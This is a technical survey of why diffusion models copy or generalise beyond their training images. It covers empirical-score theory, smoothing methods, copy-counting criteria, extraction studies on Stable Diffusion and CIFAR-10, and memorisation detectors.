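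For a sampler with the exact empirical score, the distance from $\hat s$ is zero, so all of its error comes from the other two parts. At low noise, the minimum of $L_n$ is below that of $L$, so the last part is negative and the gap between fresh and training loss is larger than the total error. The gap can be estimated from held-out data. This fits Marion and Wu's observation that the loss on held-out images can detect memorisation when distances between batches of images cannot.

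Dupuis and colleagues then bound the gap in terms of how the optimiser moves during training, for example through the size of its gradients. In their experiments on a Gaussian mixture, handwritten digits and photographs of butterflies, varying only the learning rate and batch size changed the quality of the samples. A bound that assumes an accurate score from the start cannot explain these differences.

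## Can a kernel density estimate be made to produce new samples?

Every output of a sampler that follows the empirical score is a training example plus noise, and the cut-off sets the strength of that noise. With little noise, each output is close to its source. Adding more noise merges the bumps around neighbouring examples until an output can't be traced to any one of them, but it also blurs the fine detail of the distribution. In low dimensions, an intermediate noise level is a good compromise.

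### The best cut-off

Wibisono, Wu and Yang (2024), in *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing*, ask how accurately anyone can estimate a score from $n$ examples. They assume that the data have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and that the score changes at a limited rate from place to place. Their estimator is the score of a kernel density estimate with one safeguard:

$$\frac{\nabla \hat p_h(x)}{\max\left(\hat p_h(x),\,\varepsilon\right)}, \qquad \varepsilon = n^{-2}.$$

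The density estimate is close to zero far from all the examples, and dividing by it there would greatly amplify small errors. The floor $\varepsilon$ prevents this, but it acts only where there are almost no data, so avoiding copies depends on the bandwidth $h$.

A larger bandwidth $h$ reduces one error and increases another. The accidental positions of the examples contribute a mean squared error of order $1/(nh^{d+2})$, and the blurring of the true density contributes one of order $h^2$. The two are equal at $h = n^{-1/(d+4)}$, where the total is of order $n^{-2/(d+4)}$ up to logarithmic factors. Wibisono and colleagues prove that no estimator has a better rate over all the distributions that meet their assumptions.

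Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models*, obtain a similar result for a complete sampler, using the schedule without shrinkage. They set the score to zero wherever the density estimate falls below a threshold. Score errors, added up from high noise down to a cut-off at noise scale $\sigma$, produce a total variation distance of order $n^{-1/2}\sigma^{-d/2}$. The noise left in the output adds an error of order $\sigma^\beta$, where $\beta$ is roughly the number of derivatives the density has, up to 2. Choosing $\sigma$ to balance the two errors gives a distance of order $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Kazusato Oko and colleagues had reached this rate in 2023, but only for densities that stay above a fixed positive value on a bounded region, which rules out well-separated clusters.

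For $\beta = 2$, the best noise scale at the cut-off is again $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, and the distance is of order $n^{-2/(d+4)}$. With unit-variance data, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this comes to:

| Dimension $d$ | Best noise scale, 50,000 examples | Error, 50,000 examples | Examples needed for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.013 | about 300 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.027 | 1,000 |
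| 10 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 10 million |
| 3,072 | 0.996 | 0.993 | $10^{1538}$ |

In two dimensions the compromise works well. The best noise scale is close to 0.14, the scale at which nobody could trace an output to its source among 64,000 Gaussian examples. In 3,072 dimensions there is no good cut-off. Noise as strong as the data ruins a picture, but a computer could still trace the picture to its source because the sampler is well past the collapse time at this noise level.

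Dou, Kotekal and colleagues (2024), in *From optimal score matching to optimal sampling*, call the cut-off "quite ad hoc and unprincipled". They write that a cynic might suspect Zhang and colleagues of choosing theirs to get the error they wanted. The paper's own sampler runs to zero noise and reaches the best rate without the logarithmic factors, for any degree of smoothness. The result covers only one-dimensional densities on the interval from $-1$ to 1 that stay above a fixed positive value.

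The method is consistent with the finding that the empirical score returns training examples at zero noise, because the sampler stops using that score before the noise reaches zero. With 50,000 examples from a density with two derivatives, the sampler uses a kernel-based score down to a noise scale of about 0.11. Below that, it uses a different estimate that exploits the assumed smoothness of the density. When the density has less than one derivative, even an estimate that ignores the data is good enough at low noise. The method thus switches estimates at the noise scale where early stopping would end sampling.

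### Why the rates collapse in high dimension

A kernel density estimate uses nearby examples to estimate the density at a point. Halving the width of the neighbourhood while keeping as many examples in it takes $2^d$ times as much data in $d$ dimensions. That is 4 times as much in two dimensions, about 1,000 times in ten and about $10^{925}$ times in 3,072. Other methods have the same problem under these assumptions, because the true density may have small bumps between the examples that the data don't reveal. Avoiding the problem requires assuming more about the distribution.

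One option is to assume more smoothness as the dimension grows. *Diffusion Score Estimation with Shallow Neural Networks* (Liu, Yang and Zhu, 2026) studies networks with a single hidden layer and bounds the squared score error at a fixed time by order $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$, which shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ however large $d$ is. However, its approximation result requires bounds on about $(d+3)/2$ derivatives of the score, and near $t = 0$ these bounds have to come from the smoothness of the data density. For a small colour image, that means more than 1,500 derivatives. The constants also depend on the dimension, so the exponent alone does not determine how many examples are enough. If photographs lie on a thin surface within pixel space, they have no density of the required kind.

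The thin surface can itself be the assumption.

### A larger cut-off and one denoising step

Suppose the data lie on a smooth curved $p$-dimensional surface in $d$-dimensional space. Lyu and colleagues run the sampler with the empirical score down to time $t = h^2$, with $h = n^{-1/(p+4)}$, and then take one denoising step. At this time the weight is spread over several training examples, so the step returns their weighted mean instead of a clean copy of one of them.

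Lyu and colleagues measure success by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A dense training set is already a fair approximation by this measure, though not by total variation distance, and its error is of order $n^{-1/p}$. They prove that their samples have an error of order $n^{-2/(p+4)}$, whatever the dimension $d$ of the surrounding space.

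For $p = 10$ and $n = 50{,}000$, these expressions are 0.34 for the training set and 0.21 for the new samples. Reaching 0.1 takes ten billion examples for the training set and ten million for the new samples. The method has an advantage in theory only when $p$ is 5 or more, since the two rates are equal at $p = 4$. These figures leave out constants, and the full bound for the new samples contains a factor of $p^2$, which is 100 here. The theorem therefore shows which error falls faster as $n$ grows, but not which is smaller at 50,000 examples.

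The noise added to a training example has a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds nearly the same amount to the squared distance from every nearby example, so it cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to one. The part along the surface moves the point to a new place and gives more weight to the examples near there, so their weighted mean lies close to that place. Lyu and colleagues prove that the result is, up to logarithmic factors and an error of order $h^2$, the point one would reach by walking along the surface from the training example for a random distance of order $h$. The output is therefore nearly a sample from a kernel density estimate on the surface. The method does not need a description of the surface, but it does need $h$, whose recommended value depends on $p$, so in practice one has to estimate $p$ or tune $h$.

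A local mean needs nearby training examples to average. On a surface of ordinary size, about $nh^p = n^{4/(p+4)}$ examples lie within a distance $h$ of a typical point. With 50,000 examples, that is 22 for $p = 10$ but fewer than 4 for $p = 30$. When there are so few, the mean is often close to a single training example.

The experiments used synthetic data rather than images, namely the rotations of four-dimensional space, which form a surface with $p = 6$. Lyu and colleagues placed this surface in 50 dimensions and varied $n$ from 256 to 16,384. They drew the noisy points directly from the noised training set instead of running a sampler. The training set's error fell at the predicted rate of $n^{-0.167}$ and the new samples' error at $n^{-0.2}$, apart from a slight deviation at the two largest sizes, which they attribute to the difficulty of measuring such small distances. With 2,048 examples,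 raising the surrounding dimension from 16 to 512 barely changed either error.

### Why an average of images looks blurred

The mean of neighbouring points on a curved surface lies slightly off the surface. On a circle of radius 1, averaging neighbours with a bandwidth of 0.1 moves a point inwards by about 0.005, roughly a twentieth of the 0.1 or so that the noise has moved it along the circle. Averaging can therefore give new points close to the surface, as long as the surface is nearly flat over the distance between neighbours.

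Photographs in pixel space are far from meeting this condition. Suppose a picture shows a sharp vertical edge, black on the left and white on the right, and a copy is shifted sideways by four pixels. Their mean has a grey band four pixels wide, which no shifted copy of the picture has. Each one-pixel shift changes a different column of the image, so the path through pixel space turns by a right angle at every step. Averages of neighbours would look sharp only if the training set had pictures less than a pixel apart, for every object and every kind of movement.

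### Weakening the pull towards training examples

Other methods change the formula for the empirical score throughout sampling. Baptista and colleagues test two of them. In Tikhonov regularisation, the training loss includes a penalty on the squared length of the score. If the penalty has weight $c/\sigma(t)^2$, the new minimiser is

$$-\frac{x - e^{-t}\hat D(x,t)}{\sigma(t)^2 + c},$$

which is the empirical score with a constant added to the denominator. The score now stays bounded as the noise vanishes. The weights inside $\hat D$ have not changed, however, so at low noise a path still heads for a single training example. It just runs out of time before it arrives. The remaining distance is about what a cut-off at noise scale $\sqrt c$ would leave.

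In an experiment with 20 training points in two dimensions, all 1,000 generated samples landed within 0.01 of a training point at $c = 10^{-5}$, while most stayed further away at $c = 10^{-2}$ and above. Noisy copies would give similar results. If the output were a training point plus Gaussian noise of scale $\sqrt c$, 99% of samples would land within 0.01 at $c = 10^{-5}$ and only 0.5% at $c = 10^{-2}$. The penalty prevents exact copies, but this measurement doesn't show whether it produces new samples.

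Their other formula is the estimator of Wibisono and colleagues, which stops the sum of the Gaussian terms $\exp(-\|x-y_i\|^2/2\sigma(t)^2)$ from falling below a floor $c$. If $c$ decreases suitably as $n$ grows, the estimate converges to the true score. Tikhonov regularisation with a fixed $c$ does not have this guarantee. On the same 20 points, raising the floor from 0.01 to 1 again reduced the collapse onto the data. These values would not work for images. In 3,072 dimensions, the largest Gaussian term at a typical noisy copy is about $e^{-1536}$, so a floor of 0.01 would make the estimated score almost zero at every noise level. Baptista and colleagues add that evaluating the whole mixture at every sampling step may take too much computation for large datasets.

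### Smoothing the denoiser

Another approach is to average the denoiser over small perturbations of its input. Suppose there is a training point at every whole number on a line. At low noise the ideal denoiser rounds its input to the nearest whole number, so a sampling path at 1.4 moves to 1. If we replace the output at $x$ by its average over $x + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, the output differs from $x$ by at most about 0.002. A path at 1.4 then barely moves along the line and ends near 1.4, which is not a training point. If the line lies in a higher-dimensional space, the averaged outputs are still on the line, so the sampler still brings every path onto it.

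Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023), in *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, built a sampler this way, with no neural network in the score. They average over a fixed number $M$ of perturbations and use the flow-matching schedule. Near the end of sampling, the score at each perturbed input points towards the nearest training example. They prove that, as the sampling steps become small, every output approaches the average of $M$ training examples, possibly with repeats. *Training-Free Generative Sampling via Moment-Matched Score Smoothing* (2026) starts from the same smoothed score and notes that independent random perturbations give an unbiased estimate of it.

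Scarvelis and colleagues first tried the method on a two-dimensional checkerboard pattern, with 500 training points and 5,000 fresh points for comparison. Without smoothing, the outputs were the training points. With moderate perturbations, around 0.26, the outputs were closer to the fresh points than the training set was. With perturbations of size 1, the outputs filled the gaps between the squares, and their distance to the fresh points grew rapidly.

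On butterfly pictures 128 pixels square, the method had a kernel inception distance of 0.011, against 0.022 for a DDPM trained for about five hours. This is an automatic measure of fidelity similar to FID, where lower is better, and it does not penalise copying. The method produced a picture in 0.4 seconds on a laptop processor, while the DDPM took 1.2 seconds on a graphics card. The pictures had softer details than real ones. Butterflies suit the method because the pictures line up with one another, and Scarvelis and colleagues do not expect it to work on most images in pixel space. They found that sampling could start as late as $r = 0.98$, when the input is a training image with 2% noise, so nearly all the novelty in these pictures comes from the averaging.

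For the CelebA portraits, the researchers worked with the codes of an autoencoder, a network that encodes images as shorter lists of numbers and decodes them. They trained it so that averages of neighbouring codes would decode to plausible faces. The results were better than those of a variational autoencoder, an older generative model, with the same architecture (0.092 against 0.108, where lower is better), but worse than those of the best diffusion models. They also had to discard outputs identical to a training example, because smoothing alone did not eliminate copying.

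### Smoothing the logarithm of the density

Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain why smoothing the score keeps samples near the data while widening a kernel density estimate does not. The score is the gradient of the log density, so averaging it over perturbations amounts to smoothing the log density. For example, a Gaussian with variance $v$ has log density $-x^2/2v$ plus a constant. Averaging this over perturbations with variance $s^2$ gives $-(x^2+s^2)/2v$ plus the same constant, and because the added term does not depend on $x$, the distribution is unchanged. Smoothing the density itself would widen the Gaussian to variance $v + s^2$.

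The same cancellation happens perpendicular to a flat surface that contains all the training examples. Farghly and colleagues prove that smoothing the log density in all directions is then identical to smoothing it only along the surface. For curved surfaces the two agree approximately if the perturbations perpendicular to the surface are small compared with the surface's reach. The reach is the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the surface, and for a circle it is the radius. The theorem is about the smoothed density at a positive cut-off, and a sampler matches that density only if it takes enough corrective steps. Farghly and colleagues say that rigorous bounds on generalisation need further work.

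In their toy experiments with points on a circle, the fit to fresh data improved as the perturbations grew, then got worse when they became too large. For points on a circle with a wavy outline, light smoothing reproduced the waves, heavier smoothing gave a plain circle, and still heavier smoothing collapsed all the samples onto the centre. Perturbing the same training points in different chosen directions produced quite different shapes. With few data, several surfaces fit the examples equally well, and the form of the smoothing determines which one the samples follow.

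Farghly and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, with codes of 32 numbers, and used 100 images of the digit 4 as the training set. With little smoothing of the score, the outputs matched training images, and with more they became new images that still looked like 4s. Samples from a kernel density estimate quickly lost the shape of the digit as its bandwidth grew. To measure this, the researchers used the full collection of 4s as a stand-in for the true surface. As the kernel estimate's samples moved away from the training images, they moved away from the other 4s by the same amount. Samples from the smoothed score sometimes moved closer to 4s outside the training set, which is direct evidence of new and plausible digits, though only for one digit in a compressed space.

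### Softening the weights

In *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026) change the weights $w_i$ and then train a network on the altered target. One change withholds the noise level from the network, so the target averages over all noise levels. An example's weight is then roughly inversely proportional to its distance to the power $d - 2$. In 3,072 dimensions, an image 10% further away than the nearest still has only $e^{-293}$ times its weight. The stronger change divides the exponent by a temperature $T$. At $T = 700$, the same image has 0.66 times the weight of the nearest, so the target becomes a real average over neighbours. To save computation, they include only the $K$ nearest examples and raise the temperature as the noise falls.

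The first experiment used 1,000 pictures of pet cats and 200 of caracals, which are wild cats with long ears. An ordinary diffusion model copied its training images. The model with softened weights generated, for instance, a grey cat with a caracal's face and short ears.

On larger datasets the effect on quality depended heavily on the choice of neighbours. Zhou and colleagues found them either by pixel distance or by the features that a pretrained image classifier extracts. The table gives the FID against held-out images, where lower is better:

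| Dataset and temperature | $K$ | Ordinary model | Pixel neighbours | Feature neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $T = 7/\sigma$ | 30 | 6.56 | 21.34 | 8.22 |
| CIFAR-10, $T = 7/\sigma$ | 100 | 6.56 | 51.08 | 7.98 |
| CelebA, $T = 10/\sigma$ | 30 | 7.81 | 9.48 | 8.56 |
| CelebA, $T = 10/\sigma$ | 100 | 7.81 | 60.91 | 8.19 |

Averaging over 100 pixel neighbours ruined the images, as expected from the argument about shifted edges. Zhou and colleagues attribute the better results with feature neighbours to the lower curvature of the data in feature space, which allows stronger smoothing. A simpler possibility is that feature neighbours get less weight, which keeps the target closer to a single training image. The weights still depend on pixel distance, and feature neighbours are usually further away in pixels than pixel neighbours are. The images that Zhou and colleagues show as evidence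 of novelty all come from the pixel version, while the good scores at high temperature come from the feature version, so it remains unclear whether one model can produce novel images and also score well.

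## How close do trained networks come to copying?

A sampler that uses the exact empirical score always produces copies of its training data. Trained networks only approximate that score. In published tests, the share of their outputs that are copies ranges from more than nine in ten to none in ten thousand, depending mainly on the size of the training set, the size of the network and the use of labels. The share also depends on what counts as a copy.

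### Counting copies

Most studies of small models use the one-third rule, which fails on repeated images. If the training set contains the same picture twice, a perfect copy is the same distance from both, so the rule classifies it as new. As calculated earlier, the rule also misses noisy copies whose source has close neighbours. And because it compares whole images pixel by pixel, it misses a copied object in a new scene.

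A second approach, used by Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, counts a training image as extracted if a procedure without access to it produces something within a fixed distance. The distance is the root-mean-square difference between pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the image generator Stable Diffusion produced a picture at a distance of 0.031 from a training photograph of her. A recognisable picture of Barack Obama did not count, because its four nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away. A noisy copy from a sampler that stops at $\delta = 0.01$ would be at about 0.07, so whether it counts depends on the threshold. Repeated images do not affect this test, but plain backgrounds do, because two unrelated pictures that are mostly grey are close together. The researchers therefore cut each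 picture into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between matching tiles.

The third approach compares images by the features that a neural network extracts from them. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, look for objects in generated images that also appear in a training image, identical apart from minor changes such as flips or colour shifts. They compared ten feature extractors on ten datasets. SSCD, a network built for copy detection, scored 99.9 out of 100 when two images shared one half, but only 67 when a single object from one image appeared in another. A single similarity score for the whole image is poorly suited to collages. If a generated picture combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another, it cannot be highly similar to both unless the two photographs are similar to each other. Somepalli and colleagues therefore also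 tried comparing the features piece by piece and keeping the best match. None of their datasets consisted of images with Gaussian noise, so the comparison does not show how well these measures find noisy copies.

### How small must the training set be?

Gu and colleagues trained EDM, the image model from Karras and colleagues' 2022 paper, on CIFAR-10 and applied the one-third rule to 10,000 generated images. They found no copies at any point in training with all 50,000 training images, almost none with 20,000 or 10,000, and clearly some with 5,000 or fewer. Finding no copies in 10,000 samples is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

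To compare settings, they looked for the largest training set at which at least 90% of outputs are copies. They used a smaller version of the network and trained it ten times longer than usual, for 40,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was about 1,000 images. Above it, copying declined gradually, from 92% at 1,000 images to 61% at 2,000 and 9% at 5,000. The threshold varied with the data and the network:

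| Training data and network | Largest training set with at least 90% copies |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 pixels | about 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 16×16 pixels | slightly over 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 8×8 pixels | about 8,000 |
| FFHQ faces, 64×64 pixels | 500 to 1,000 |
| FFHQ faces, 32×32 pixels | about 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 pixels, network 2.5 times as wide | about 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 pixels, network with six times as many blocks | 1,000 to 2,000 |

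The collapse time does not predict the effect of resolution. For unit-variance data, the formula gives a collapse time of 2.70 for 1,000 images of 32×32 pixels and 1.21 for 8,000 images of 8×8 pixels. A sampler using the exact empirical score therefore settles on a training example much earlier in sampling for the larger images, yet the networks copied the larger images less. The formula describes a sampler that always copies, whereas Gu and colleagues measured how close a network gets to that sampler. The same network can match it more easily when each image has fewer pixels.

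The threshold rose steadily with network width. It also rose with depth from 2 to 6 blocks per resolution, but fell beyond that. When trained on the same 1,000 images, a U-Net called DDPM++ produced copies in over 90% of its outputs, compared with about 45% for a variant called NCSN++. U-Nets have skip connections, which carry detail from the input side to the output side. Keeping only one of these, at full resolution, preserved almost all of the copying in both networks. More varied data lowered the threshold only slightly.

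Strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, sharply reduced copying but worsened the pictures. With 1,000 training images, a weight decay of 0.05 reduced copying from 92% to 14% and raised the FID (lower is better) from 8 to 41. Gu and colleagues computed the FID against the training set, which gives copies better scores, so part of the increase may reflect the drop in copying. Moderate weight decay, batch size and averaging the network weights over training made little difference.

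### Why meaningless labels increase copying

Many diffusion models receive a label along with the noisy image. Gu and colleagues trained three kinds of model on CIFAR-10, one without labels, one with the ten true classes, and one in which every training image had its own label. The table gives the percentage of copies:

| Training images | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
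| No labels | 92.1 | 60.9 | 34.6 | 17.1 | 9.0 |
| Ten true classes | 96.6 | 79.5 | 55.6 | 37.6 | 23.0 |
| One label per image | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

Random labels increased copying about as much as true ones, so the information in the labels does not cause the effect. Copying depends on the number of different labels. With 5,000 training images, about 10% of generated images were copies when all the training images shared one label, and more than 90% were copies with 1,000 random labels.

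The kernel density estimate explains the direction of this effect. The optimum for each label covers only the images that share it, so 1,000 labels for 5,000 images leave about five bumps per label. When each image has its own label, there is only one bump per label, and the ideal denoiser returns the same picture whatever the noisy input is. The network then only has to learn which picture goes with which label, and no longer has to reproduce the abrupt changes between examples that make the unlabelled optimum hard to fit.

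The explanation overestimates the amount of copying. With 5,000 images in ten classes, each class has 500 images. If the network learned each class separately, over 90% of its outputs should be copies, as they are when it trains on 1,000 unlabelled images. Only 23% were, about what one would expect from training on 3,000 to 4,000 unlabelled images. All classes share most of the network's weights, so the network still has to fit the whole training set.

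On the full set of 50,000 images, the unlabelled model produced no copies, but when each image had its own label, more than 65% of the outputs were copies. The two networks are the same except for an extra layer that reads the labels. Lack of storage is therefore unlikely to be the main reason why the unlabelled model did not copy, even though the images contain 154 million pixel values and the EDM network has only about 56 million parameters.

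Captions in text-to-image models also act as labels, and many belong to a single image. Gu and colleagues tested the effect of captions by further training Stable Diffusion on small sets of photographs. With 400 photographs, 22% of outputs were copies when every caption was "a picture", and 47% were copies when the caption named the class. With 2,000 photographs, both figures were below 1%. LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the network, produced no copies with the smallest add-on, even when trained on 400 photographs.

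### Copies from large image generators

The first studies of copying in large models date from 2022 and 2023. Somepalli and colleagues trained models on 300 and 3,000 celebrity portraits and compared them with an existing model trained on the full set of 30,000. The two small-data models reproduced training images, while the existing model made portraits very similar but not identical to training images. The researchers detected no copying in a model trained on ImageNet, but they found clear copying in Stable Diffusion, even though it was initially trained on over two billion images. They searched only 12 million of those images for matches, so they probably undercounted the copies.

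Nasr and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion without using its internals. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-repeated training images, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so they flagged a probable copy when at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical to one another. They extracted over a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen together. This total equals about 0.03% of the number of captions they tried on Stable Diffusion, even though they had chosen the captions most likely to work.

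They also ran an attack on CIFAR-10, as *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) recounts. They trained 16 models without labels, each on a random half of the dataset, and generated about a million images. Among these they found 1,280 different training images, or 2.6% of the dataset. Gu and colleagues found none, but they generated only a hundredth as many images and trained their model on the full dataset, which is twice as much data.

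*Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), a follow-up by Somepalli and colleagues, tested images made from real users' prompts, since ordinary users do not type in training captions. It used SSCD to compare about 100,000 of these images with a subset of the training data, and about 1,200 of them (1.2%) had a similarity above 0.5. Some of these matches were false alarms caused by simple textures, and the search missed other matches because it covered only part of the training data. The 1.2% is not directly comparable with the 0.03% of Nasr and colleagues, which is the share of captions that yield a near-exact copy rather than the share of images that resemble a training image.

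Evidence on newer products consists of individual cases, which don't give a copying rate. *GenAI Confessions* (2025), which tests ways of finding out whether a model was trained on a given image, uses 74 images apparently memorised by Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 10 apparently memorised by Midjourney v6. The detection studies of 2026 described below still use Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2, which came out in 2022. Measuring a copying rate as Nasr and colleagues did for CIFAR-10 requires a searchable training set, and companies seldom publish theirs. The 2022–2023 figures are therefore weak evidence of how often current image and video generators copy.

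### Repeated images

Nasr and colleagues started from repeated images because earlier work had found them to be orders of magnitude more likely to be memorised than others. The exact formula accounts for only part of this. Under that formula, an image that appears 100 times among 160 million makes up one in 1.6 million outputs of a sampler that uses no labels. This is 100 times the share of an image that appears once, but still very rare.

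Repetition has a much stronger effect when the model is given a caption, because the caption narrows down the training set. Suppose a person's name appears in the captions of 105 training images, 100 of which are the same publicity photograph. That photograph then has about 95% of the weight under that name. The network also sees this pairing of name and photograph 100 times as often as a pairing that appears once, so it has more opportunity to learn it. The repetitions do not have to be exact, since the weighted mean of several slightly different versions of a photograph still looks like that photograph. Nasr and colleagues therefore searched for near-duplicates as well as identical files.

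Repeated images are thus among the most likely to be copied, and the one-third rule cannot detect copies of them. Somepalli and colleagues note that developers of large models had already been removing duplicates from their training data to reduce copying. Isolated images are also at risk, since Merger and Goldt found that networks copy them first.

### The noise levels that matter

The empirical score is most likely to produce copies at low noise, where it points straight at the nearest training example. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared an EDM network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, another trained on all 50,000, and the ideal denoiser for the 1,000-image set. They added noise to held-out images, denoised them in a single step and applied the one-third rule to the results. Below a noise scale of 0.3, nearly all outputs of the ideal denoiser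 were copies. The network trained on 1,000 images, by contrast, hardly copied at all at the lowest noise and copied most between noise scales of about 1 and 5, in up to 26% of cases. When it was used as a sampler, however, 92% of its outputs were copies.

To find out which part of the process was responsible, the researchers let one network run the sampler and replaced it with the other over part of the noise range. Each figure comes from 256 samples:

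| Noise scales run by the other network | Copies, mainly using the 1,000-image network | Copies, mainly using the 50,000-image network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0% |
| Above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0% |
| 0.14 to 8.4 | 0% | 92.2% |
| Below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0% |

Only the middle range of noise scales made a difference in this experiment. In the schedule with shrinkage, a noise scale of 0.14 corresponds to $t = 0.01$, the cut-off in Li and colleagues' two-dimensional demonstration. A sampler that stops there skips only noise scales that had no effect here. By then the picture is already recognisable, and any competent denoiser can finish it, including one that does not copy training data.

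Dodson and colleagues explain the pattern by where the network is trained. In high dimensions, the noisy versions of an image lie in a thin shell around it. If a held-out image differs from its nearest training image by 0.5 in every coordinate, the two are 27.7 apart. At a noise scale of 0.14, the training image's shell extends from about 7.4 to 8.1, while the noisy held-out image is about 28.8 away. The network has never been trained at such a point, so its architecture determines what it does there. At a noise scale of 5, the shell extends from 266 to 289, and the noisy held-out image is about 278 away, well within that range. The network has been trained on such inputs, but its learned behaviour is still close to copying because one training example still has nearly all the weight. At a noise scale of 20, the weight is spread over many examples, and the ideal denoiser behaves almost like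 a linear function that depends only on the mean and covariance of the data.

If the middle range of noise scales causes copying, leaving it out of training should reduce copying. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars, 78.8% of the images generated after standard training were copies. Leaving out noise scales from 1 to 5 reduced this to 0.7% and improved the FID from 3.72 to 2.35. On 1,024 greyscale portraits, omitting a similar range reduced copying from 75% to 9%. The sampler still passes through the omitted range, where the network has to extrapolate from the noise levels on either side. These datasets are small and standard training copies heavily on them, so the results do not show whether omitting the range would help or harm a model trained on millions of images.

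### Overfitting without copying

Large models that rarely copy also denoise their training images more accurately than held-out ones. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured the denoising error of EDM and its successor EDM2 on training and held-out images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The relative gap between the two errors was largest at intermediate noise levels. It grew with longer training and larger models, and shrank with more data. At some noise levels, the error on held-out images eventually rose while the training error kept falling, which is classical overfitting. Dividing CIFAR-10 into more groups and giving the model each image's group as a label widened the gap and moved it to higher noise levels, consistent with the label results of Gu and colleagues.

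Their explanation uses a kernel density estimate. They place training points on a circle, blur them with Gaussian noise of scale $h$ and take the ideal denoiser for the blurred distribution as a model of an imperfect network. At noise scale $\sigma$ its output is

$$\frac{h^2 x + \sigma^2 \hat D(x)}{\sigma^2 + h^2},$$

where $\hat D$ is the ideal denoiser for the training points at noise scale $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + h^2}$. When $\sigma$ is much smaller than $h$, the output is almost the input itself, so the error is the same for training and held-out points. At very high noise, it is the mean of the training set in both cases. A gap can only appear in between, and a smaller $h$ makes it larger. This reproduces the shape of the measured curves. It does not explain how networks produce new images, however, because a sampler that used this denoiser exactly would return a training point plus noise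 of scale $h$, which is a noisy copy.

Kaiser and Kollmann then asked whether the overfitting affects the images a model generates. At intermediate points of the sampling process, they had the network predict the clean image and compared its features with those of the 20 most similar training images and the 20 most similar held-out images of the same class. On ImageNet, the predictions were closer to the training images, and this preference grew with longer training and larger models. Similarity to the held-out images also rose, but by less than similarity to the training images.

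*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* cites this work as the most striking evidence that a model can overfit its training objective and still generate new samples. A gap between training and held-out error therefore does not prove that a model is copying. Kaiser and Kollmann leave open how the preference for training images relates to copying in the finished samples.

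### Looking for sharp basins in the score

Detectors can find memorised images from the score, without searching the training set. Text-to-image models usually compute the score twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference to follow the prompt more closely. In 2024, Yuxin Wen and colleagues proposed a detector that measures the magnitude of this difference. If a prompt belongs to a single training image, the score with the prompt pulls strongly towards that image, which makes the difference unusually large.

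*Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) argues that the length of the difference between the scores with and without the prompt is a good indicator of memorisation only when the log density curves about equally in every direction, which holds at high noise. At low noise, the proposed method uses the angle between this difference and the score without the prompt, because the two align more closely for memorised prompts. The detector combines both measures and needs only two evaluations of the network with the prompt and two without, all on pure noise. On Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2, it outperformed other detectors that generate no image and was about five times as fast as the previous best method.

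Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measure how strongly the scores around an image point inwards. A strong inward pull means that the image sits in a narrow basin, where nearby points flow back to it. Near a training example, the divergence of the exact empirical score is $-d/\sigma(t)^2$, or about −155,000 for a small colour image at $t = 0.01$. For standard Gaussian data, the divergence of the true score is only −3,072. But if photographs lie on a surface with 30 dimensions, the true score also pulls strongly back towards that surface, and its divergence is within 1% of the empirical one. A narrow basin alone is therefore weak evidence of memorisation. Verma and colleagues compare training images with held-out images or, in text-to-image models, subtract the value measured without the prompt.

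In a network trained on 1,024 small portraits, the difference between training and held-out images appeared after 65,000 training steps, and the first copies appeared among the samples after 90,000. Verma and colleagues repeatedly add noise to an image and denoise it to reach basins that ordinary sampling misses. They prove that with the exact empirical score, this process stays at an isolated training image with high probability. For example, if 50,000 images all differed from one another by 0.5 in every coordinate, noise of scale 2 would dislodge the process less than once in a million cycles.

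For a network trained on 4,096 portraits, only 0.1% of ordinary samples were copies, but after 500 cycles more than 30% were. Testing only ordinary samples can therefore greatly underestimate how many training images a model can reproduce. However, cycling requires access to the model's intermediate steps, which users of a commercial service may not have.

Some stable endpoints are not memorised images. Early in the training of one CIFAR-10 network, 51% of the processes settled on stripes, nearly uniform colours and other pictures that matched no single training image. The share fell to 1% later in training. Telling such endpoints from memorised images still requires the training set.

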